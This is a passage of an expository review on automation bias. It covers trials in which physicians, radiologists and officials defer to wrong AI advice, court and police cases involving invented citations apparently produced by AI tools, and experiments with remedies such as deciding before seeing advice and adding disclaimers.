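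The physicians also had to assess every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, so the experiment did not test a quick response to a citation. The researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the physicians could not defer to a famous institution. Resistance was low after the physicians had read the evidence, which suggests that opening the source may not be enough. The effect could be larger or smaller in a busy clinic, where physicians might glance at a citation number and a respected name.

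### Training in AI and planted errors

Physicians who know that language models make mistakes might be more careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

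Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used them.

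The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. The effect on those three was probably larger, and would be 28 points if the other three were unaffected.

This gap is between physicians who received good advice and those who received bad advice, so it includes the benefit of the good advice as well as any harm from the bad. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it could not show whether physicians with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

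The trial also cannot show that the training was useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had completed it, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. The training may have reduced the damage without eliminating it.

The trial also does not show that the physicians deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice on a difficult case.

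Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also reviewed by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

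### The form of the explanation

A fuller explanation might help professionals tell good advice from bad by giving them more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

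The table compares each group's accuracy with that of radiologists who had no AI. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (n.s.) | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (n.s.) | 80.0% |
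| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with hardly any explanation. Their larger gain with step-by-step reasoning could have come from accepting right answers more often, or from seeing more accurate answers.

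The researchers tried to eliminate the second explanation in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two groups. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. This smaller set excluded the cases where the AI made the most difference, so the result does not rule out a benefit.

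The list of diagnoses seems to have misled radiologists most. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so length does not explain this. A list may look as if someone has already considered the alternatives, which could discourage a radiologist from thinking of others. The list format may also have happened to fail on the most deceptive cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong for seven of the 20 patients in that format, compared with five for the diagnosis alone and four for step-by-step reasoning, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference.

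### Following an error or sharing it

A doctor may give the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without having followed it, because some errors are easy to make without help. To account for this, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which physicians could see an AI assistant's suggestions with consultations in which they could not. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of them, the assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced its suggestions in the background.

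Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

The comparison with hidden suggestions suggests that physicians would have made most of the 29 matching errors anyway, and that seeing the suggestion added about 17 percentage points. Without that comparison, the researchers might have blamed the assistant for all 29 errors. The roughly 17-point increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and its confidence interval runs from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase, so the study is compatible with both no effect and a serious one.

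The assistant appeared to help most on difficult cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm on the easiest, where it fell by 8. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They classed a case as difficult if unassisted physicians had often got it wrong, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations. If all three physicians happened to get a case right, it would count as easy, and the assisted group could then only equal them or do worse. The apparent benefit for less able physicians has the same weakness, because the researchers judged ability by the same unassisted consultations.

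The physicians had no reference books or search tools in either condition, so the study does not show how the assistant compares with ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Real patients and familiar tasks

All these experiments used exam questions, written cases or simulations. Professionals might be more careful when a real patient is in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the appointment. The chatbot asked about symptoms, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists read the report just before the patient came in.

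Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who had not, to test whether the chatbot's reports had changed the specialists' decisions. The classifier did no better than chance (P = 0.81), and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly between the groups. They regard this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written.

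The researchers compared 576 notes from patients who had used the chatbot with 300 from patients who had not. This comparison is good evidence that specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, but weak evidence about whether they deferred to errors, because the analysis did not separate correct reports from incorrect ones. If 5% of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists followed half of those, only about 14 notes would have changed, too few for a classifier of this kind to detect reliably.

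The chatbot's conclusions also agreed with the specialists' in most cases and explicitly contradicted them in fewer than 6%. Many of the remaining notes were blank. If a specialist would have reached the same conclusion without the chatbot's report, their agreement doesn't show that they followed it.

The way the hospitals used the reports may also have protected the specialists. The researchers had the report appear on the patient's phone to prevent copying, and specialists spent about 15 seconds on it. But 72 of the 111 specialists rated the chatbot as useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features, so the suggestions presumably influenced some decisions.

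Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give a broader reason to expect people to defer less to AI at work. They compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, most of which were not chatbots, to find out why only some found automation bias. Five of the studies that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts unfamiliar tasks. Three tested experts on tasks like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found little or no bias all used experts on familiar tasks.

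The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a small number of studies that differed in many other ways. The review says that nine studies found automation bias, but it describes ten. Familiarity with the task evidently did not prevent automation bias among the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment or the physicians in Pakistan, who were diagnosing cases of the kind they see at work. Their decisions in those experiments had no consequences for patients. Marcoccia and colleagues found that members of the public asked an AI for advice less often when they were paid for accuracy, so responsibility for a patient could plausibly have a similar effect on doctors.

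### Officials, lawyers and judges

Public officials use algorithmic scores to decide whom to inspect, support or investigate. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people respond to such scores in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments found no automation bias, and neither did a third with 1,345 civil servants.

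The experiment compared an algorithm with a human expert, so the result shows only that people did not give the algorithm more weight than the expert. They may still have given too much weight to both. The physicians who were equally misled by an AI and a human expert would also show no automation bias by this standard, although the advice harmed their decisions.

In the second experiment, the 904 participants relied more on a forecast of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is often negatively stereotyped, whether the forecast came from the algorithm or the expert. This fits Chaiken and Ledgerwood's point that people apply a rule such as "experts know best" when it suits them. An official could use an algorithm's apparent neutrality to justify a conclusion they already favoured.

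The civil servants did not show this pattern. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The publicity may have made officials more alert to biased predictions, so the result might not hold elsewhere or a few years later. None of the three experiments used advice from a language model, which could have added a persuasive explanation to the score.

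Lawyers and judges deal with legitimacy cues every day, but far fewer experiments have tested how they respond to a language model's errors than how doctors do. In Suttle and Lillis's study, law graduates compared arguments but did not decide cases, and the judges were language models.

The medical results may not apply to law. A housing lawyer who reads that section 48 allows a deduction for repainting can check the statute, whereas a dermatologist often cannot settle a diagnosis by looking up one passage. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for bad citations. But legal authority can be more binding than medical authority. A doctor may depart from a guideline if the patient's condition calls for it, while a judge may have to follow a higher court's precedent, so an invented precedent that nobody checked could decide a case.

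Researchers could give lawyers a memo, a deadline and access to a legal database. The memo would cite a real case that supports its conclusion, a real case that does not, or an invented case. A quick search would expose the invented case, although some lawyers have cited invented cases in court filings without searching for them. The real case that does not support the conclusion would turn up in the search, and a lawyer would have to read it to find the problem. If lawyers behave like the dermatologists, some would read it and still think that it supported the memo.

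### How far expertise protects

Experience reduces reliance on wrong advice but does not eliminate it. The review of medical education mentioned above reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar pattern among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their own estimates.

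For estimates like these, researchers often measure reliance as the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and that family doctors in an earlier study gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes. In a related analysis of their own data, they found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers almost as much as the pathologists' own first estimates did.

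The pathologists gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Such rates depend heavily on the denominator. The dermatologists abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong advice 17 times, which is 2% of all their decisions but 35% of the 48 in which they could have done so. The 2% describes how much harm occurred with an assistant that was usually right, but the 35% is a better guide to how well physicians would catch its mistakes if it became less accurate.

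Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they followed it, but they did not abandon correct estimates more often. The task involved images and numbers instead of text, so the effect may differ for a chatbot's written advice.

Expertise seems to protect professionals best when they can see the fault in the material in front of them. The dermatologists rejected nearly all of CORA's wrong answers when they could see that the passages did not support them. They did much worse when the passages looked convincing, just as the screening readers did when the AI failed to mark a cancer. Their caution also led them to reject 33 of 50 correct answers whose citations they found unsupportive.

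The protection may also weaken if professionals rely on AI for long enough. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths called adenomas. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection aid, and in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without the aid in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain the fall. If the endoscopists lost some of their skill, they would also have become less able to notice what the aid missed.

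## Cases from courts, police and government

Most of the professionals in these experiments worked on exam questions or simulated patients, so a misleading citation could do no lasting harm. In the past few years, invented or unsupported material has also appeared in documents with real consequences, including two court orders, a police report and a federal funding policy. An AI tool is the suspected source in all four cases, but the evidence ranges from an admission to little more than a guess.

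None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody can repeat a divorce hearing with genuine precedents to see whether the judge would have ruled differently. A case can show that an unsupported cue passed every check and ended up in a decision, but it can rarely show that the cue changed the outcome.

### An order blocking a Mississippi law

On 20 July 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that stopped Mississippi from enforcing a new law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Such an order pauses a law for a short time while a court considers the case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) summarises what the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later found in that order.

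The order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It cited sworn statements from four people who appear nowhere in the court record, and it claimed without evidence that three institutions had cancelled programmes because of the law. It also attributed four quotations to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. These false quotations were legitimacy cues on the central question of what the law prohibited.

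Wingate (2025) explained the errors three months later in a letter requested by the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting, had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case file. The court then published the resulting early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

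The letter establishes that the clerk used AI, but not which errors the AI introduced, because Wingate did not release the clerk's prompts or Perplexity's answers. A faithful summary of the case file could not have included four people who appear nowhere in it. Either Perplexity added them, which would make this a case of a model introducing unbacked cues, or they came from another source the letter does not mention.

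Wingate's account of the missed review is also incomplete. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days after the order appeared, and the court replaced it with a corrected version. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in the same month. The accidental release of a draft cannot explain why the case was still in the corrected order. Either the court also skipped the citation check on the second version, or the check missed a case that a search by name should have exposed.

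The court then backdated the corrected order to 20 July, removed the original from public view and refused the state's request to restore it, calling the mistakes "clerical". Wingate wrote in his letter that he feared people might cite the faulty draft in future cases. The appeals judges wrote that they were lucky the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's later preliminary injunction, which had extended the block on the law, and sent the case to a different judge. The fabrications that the court listed were in the two versions of the restraining order, not in the injunction, so the decision is not a clear example of a court striking down a ruling because AI wrote part of it. The majority also criticised Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedents, an error judges can make without AI. Two of the three judges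 joined the full opinion, and the third joined only the paragraph that set out the result. The opinion relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional.

It is unclear whether the false material influenced Wingate. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that it had not. In his letter, Wingate describes the mistakes as failures to confirm information, not errors in his core legal reasoning. He may have decided to block the law and left the clerk to write up the reasons, in which case the citations came after the decision, like those Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalised. His later injunction is consistent with this, although a judge who has already blocked a law may be reluctant to change his mind.

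Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had a similar problem at about the same time. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he and Wingate acknowledge that their staff used generative AI to draft faulty orders.

### A divorce order in Georgia

Watkins's (2025) opinion for the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam* traces two invented cases from a filing by one side's lawyer into a judge's order. In the Mississippi case, the false material came from the judge's own staff.

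Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, through a published notice instead of delivering the papers to her. A spouse who uses this method must first make a reasonable effort to find the other. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case. She said that she had moved to Texas after they separated, and that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her.

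Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed Shahid's request in a filing that cited the two invented cases. The judge denied the request in an order that cited the same two cases and, as far as the appeal opinion shows, no real ones. Lynch appears to have drafted the order. Judges in many US courts let the winning side draft an order for them to sign, which saves time but can let that side's mistakes into the ruling.

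The judge's signature made the two cases seem more trustworthy. A reader would expect Lynch's filing to be selective because it argued for one side, but the order presented the cases as the court's reasons. Anyone who read the order later would have assumed that a judge had found the cases relevant, and would probably also have assumed that someone had read them.

Shahid pointed out on appeal that the cases did not exist. Lynch did not address this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were either invented or unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support. She cited one of the invented cases to request legal fees that Georgia law does not allow for appeals.

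The trial court's order nearly stood because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally defers to the trial court and presumes that it followed the law. Watkins and his colleagues held that the two invented cases were enough to rebut that presumption. They vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most their rules allowed.

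This case has the clearest evidence here that a decision-maker relied on an unbacked cue. But the appeals court did not decide whether Esaam had looked hard enough for his wife, Shahid, so the trial judge might have reached the same result using real precedents. Shahid certainly did not get a decision based on real law, and she had to appeal for another chance at one.

The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker. The appeals court wrote that the filings looked like the work of generative AI but said it could "only speculate" about Lynch's brief. It made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the trial court's order.

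The court observed that 73% of the citations in Lynch's brief were bogus and called this consistent with the use of a general-purpose language model. It cited Stanford research in which such models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. This comparison adds little evidence of model use, because the Stanford figure measures wrong answers to a particular kind of question, not the share of bad citations in a brief, and the two figures could easily be similar by chance. The large number of invented cases is better evidence, because a careless lawyer working from a legal database might misread a case but would be unlikely to cite one that does not exist.

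### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force advised the city's safety advisory group, a committee of local officials and other bodies that makes recommendations about public events. On 16 October, the group advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to Maccabi supporters. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

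The police report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but no such match took place. The police inspectorate for England and Wales reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people for *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that his force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The inspectors received conflicting evidence, but AI is the likely source because this second account is specific and comes from inside the force.

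Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. The table gives five of them.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | The match never took place |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024 | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Dutch police knew of one person in a canal, a Maccabi fan whom pro-Palestinian demonstrators had apparently thrown in |
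| The fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The interviewee attributed only the first error to AI. The figure of 5,000 officers may have come from a misunderstanding, because the Dutch commanders said they had mentioned it when describing a different match, in Paris. Most of the other errors exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the Maccabi fans' part in it. Cooke attributes the imbalance to confirmation bias, meaning that the police gave more weight to information that fitted their expectations. The statement about West Ham gave only an opponent, a competition and a date, so it was a weaker argument for a ban than the false claims about violence. Without Copilot's error, the report would still have contained seven inaccuracies.

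The timing also makes it unlikely that the invented match caused the original decision. On 16 October, the group advised against selling tickets to Maccabi fans, and the oral briefing it heard that day did not mention the match. Cooke thinks the police commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban, but he does not date the Copilot search. If the search took place after 16 October, the match could have affected only the later decision to keep the ban. The group's chair had said the meeting on 24 October would consider the question afresh, relying on the police report.

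Some accounts make the link sound closer. Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report* states that the Copilot error "had helped police justify the move". This is a fair description of the written justification, but it does not mean that anybody voted for the ban because of the match.

The safety advisory group had little reason to look up a fixture list, because a police intelligence report carries official standing and a reader would assume that specialists had checked it. But some of the information had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not worked on the report. Cooke concluded that the police had argued so strongly for the ban that the group had "little or no option" but to accept it. The group deferred to the police rather than to Copilot, and had no way of knowing that an AI tool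 was involved.

The inspectors also found faults unrelated to AI. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban, threw away the handwritten notes of its meeting with the Dutch police, and failed to remove sensitive intelligence from the report. Someone then leaked the report to the press, and journalists began to question its claims. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later said it could not rule out political pressure. Cooke found no evidence that political interference or antisemitism had influenced individual officers.

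Guildford retired after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. On 26 August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, three other officers and a staff member. It had found an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, the staff member and one of the officers, and of possible misconduct by the other two officers. The staff member faces an allegation of taking false information from AI searches and doing nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations against the officers mostly concern their oversight of the report and its lack of balance. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

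In its full report, published that September, the inspectorate still described the evidence about Copilot as contradictory, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

### Studies cited in a health policy

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the rules of its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to require funded organisations to teach "body literacy", which it described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices supported this idea with seven citations. A group of counties and health organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up every citation.

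Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) quotes Talmor's findings and the judge's opinion at length. Talmor could not find two of the articles in any journal. Three other citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles resembled those of articles the authors had published elsewhere. Those articles did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make decisions. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two citations.

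The judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing a pattern, and the ruling does not establish that the department used AI, because it does not identify a tool, a user or a prompt. Real authors attached to altered titles and the wrong journals are typical of the references that language models invent. A person working from memory or from a bad reference list could make similar mistakes, though two articles that do not exist are harder to explain that way. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) notes that people had suspected AI-generated citations in federal health policy before.

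The department had a reason to want evidence because the law reserves 75% of the programme's money for replicating projects that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work. The department required these replications to include body literacy too, although it acknowledged in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching it. Crosscheck concludes that the false citations appeared where the department needed research that did not exist.

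That is a plausible motive for adding citations, but it makes it less likely that the citations changed anyone's mind. If officials chose the policy first and then searched for support, they used the studies to persuade applicants, courts and the public. If an AI-written summary of the research convinced an official, the same citations helped to cause the policy. The published parts of the court record do not show which of these happened, but drafts or emails from the department might.

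The *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily stopped the department from carrying out the policy. The citations were only part of the judge's reasoning. Public Citizen, a campaign group, quotes him as finding that the department had imposed unexplained requirements, and that advising teenagers on avoiding pregnancy without discussing contraception seemed to contradict the scientific evidence. The judge might therefore have blocked the policy even if the seven citations had been accurate. The plaintiffs got only part of what they wanted. Common Dreams reports that the judge did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already ended.

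### Counting invented citations

Four cases cannot show how common the problem is. The largest public list is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It covers court decisions worldwide that discuss AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. By 17 May 2026, it had 1,455 decisions. By 10 October, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The list grew by about five decisions a day between those dates, although some additions may have been older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

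Vaquill AI also analysed the US entries and found that 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October. The database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587, and many of the others end with a warning or an order to explain the error.

The database is a less reliable guide to which tools people used. The court or the record identified a tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries mention products sold to lawyers, which the Stanford audit found also make errors. The database lists the tool only as "implied" in 321 entries. Charlotin includes some decisions in which a court suspected AI use but did not confirm it, so people may have written a few of the false citations without AI.

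The count of filings with invented cases could grow even if AI's error rate stayed the same. More people may be using AI, opposing lawyers may be checking citations more often, and judges may be more willing to write about the invented cases they find. The database cannot provide a rate because nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

### Caught and uncaught errors

The database also provides little information on how often false citations influence judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, lawyers suing an airline filed at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The Fifth Circuit later pointed out that one of them listed a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, among the judges who had supposedly decided the case, a particularly convincing authority cue. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers who had cited them submitted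 what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

The judge in *Mata* imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. The cases ChatGPT invented had misled the lawyers, at least at first, but not the judge. Many entries in the database are similar, because a judge who writes that a case does not exist has usually noticed in time to disregard it. These entries are good evidence that people who use AI fail to check its citations, but they are also evidence that courts can catch the false ones.

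If everyone believes an invented case, it is never recorded as false. The known cases will understate how often judges rely on false citations whenever those that judges believe are less likely to be discovered than those they don't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 filings contain invented cases. Opponents or judges spot 900 of them before the ruling, and judges cite the other 100 in their reasons. Appeals then expose 5 of those 100. There would be 905 known cases, of which 5, or about 0.6%, had appeared in a ruling, while the true share would be 10%.

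Invented cases are easier to catch than real cases that do not support the claim. Three of the health department's citations named the wrong journals and appeared to refer to real articles that did not support its policy. Audits of research agents found far more links to real pages that did not support the claim than dead links. If legal filings are similar, the invented cases that attract attention may be a small share of the faulty citations.

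Researchers could avoid much of this bias by drawing a random sample of court orders and checking every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. Orders written before chatbots became widely available would provide a baseline for ordinary human error. A rise above that baseline would suggest that AI had contributed, even if no one could say which tool had produced a particular mistake. The study would show how often courts relied on authorities that did not support their orders, but not how many outcomes had changed as a result.

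All four main cases came to light because somebody outside the institution had a reason to check. Mississippi's lawyers, Shahid and the groups suing the health department all wanted to contest the documents that contained the errors, and the police report had reached journalists during a national controversy. Most decisions don't attract such scrutiny. If the tenant gives up her deposit because of an invented statute, no opposing lawyer will look it up and there will be no ruling to appeal.

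## Trials of ways to reduce undue deference

Few readers have anyone to check a chatbot's citations for them, so researchers have tried to make readers more careful, change the answers they see, and make models check their own sources. Legislators and courts have also imposed duties on the people who build and use these systems.

A remedy is useful only if it reduces people's willingness to follow wrong advice more than their willingness to follow right advice. Many trials report only that people relied on the AI less, which could leave them better or worse off.

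### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an easy answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). An AI tool can do this by making people either answer before they see its advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

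In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was not a language model, picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The three designs made others choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

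When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that people's accuracy on the rest, where it was right, fell from about 72% to 67%. This estimate is approximate because the published averages are statistically adjusted. People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

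The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to choose deciding first over a 30-second delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use, and those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which makes user satisfaction a poor basis for choosing a design.

Deciding first can also lead people to use good advice more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, which asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. One group worked alone and scored 33%. A second group could consult ChatGPT from the start and scored 49%. A third group answered first without ChatGPT and scored 38%, then saw each puzzle again with ChatGPT available and scored 67%.

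ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the trial did not test whether people resist bad advice. The third group also used about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts as the second, 1.33 per person against 0.63. They may have become curious about whether their first answer was right, as the researchers' theory predicts. But they may have taken the repeat of the puzzle as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Giving the second group two attempts with ChatGPT would help separate these explanations.

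Forcing does not always help. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. The dermatologists who used CORA all answered first, and still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. Deciding first probably also helps less when a person has no basis for an answer. If the tenant had to guess whether her landlord could keep the deposit, she would have little reason to defend her guess against a confident reply.

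### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A general warning is the easiest remedy to add, and most chatbots already have one. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another study, warnings about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

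Bo, Wan and Anderson got a better result from a general disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They had about 400 people answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate the number of objects in photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, then answered again. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table shows the results for logic questions on which the participant and the AI disagreed.

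| Form of the advice | Adopted correct advice | Did not switch to incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% |

The last column includes people whose first answer was also wrong, so it is a slightly looser measure than resistance to incorrect advice.

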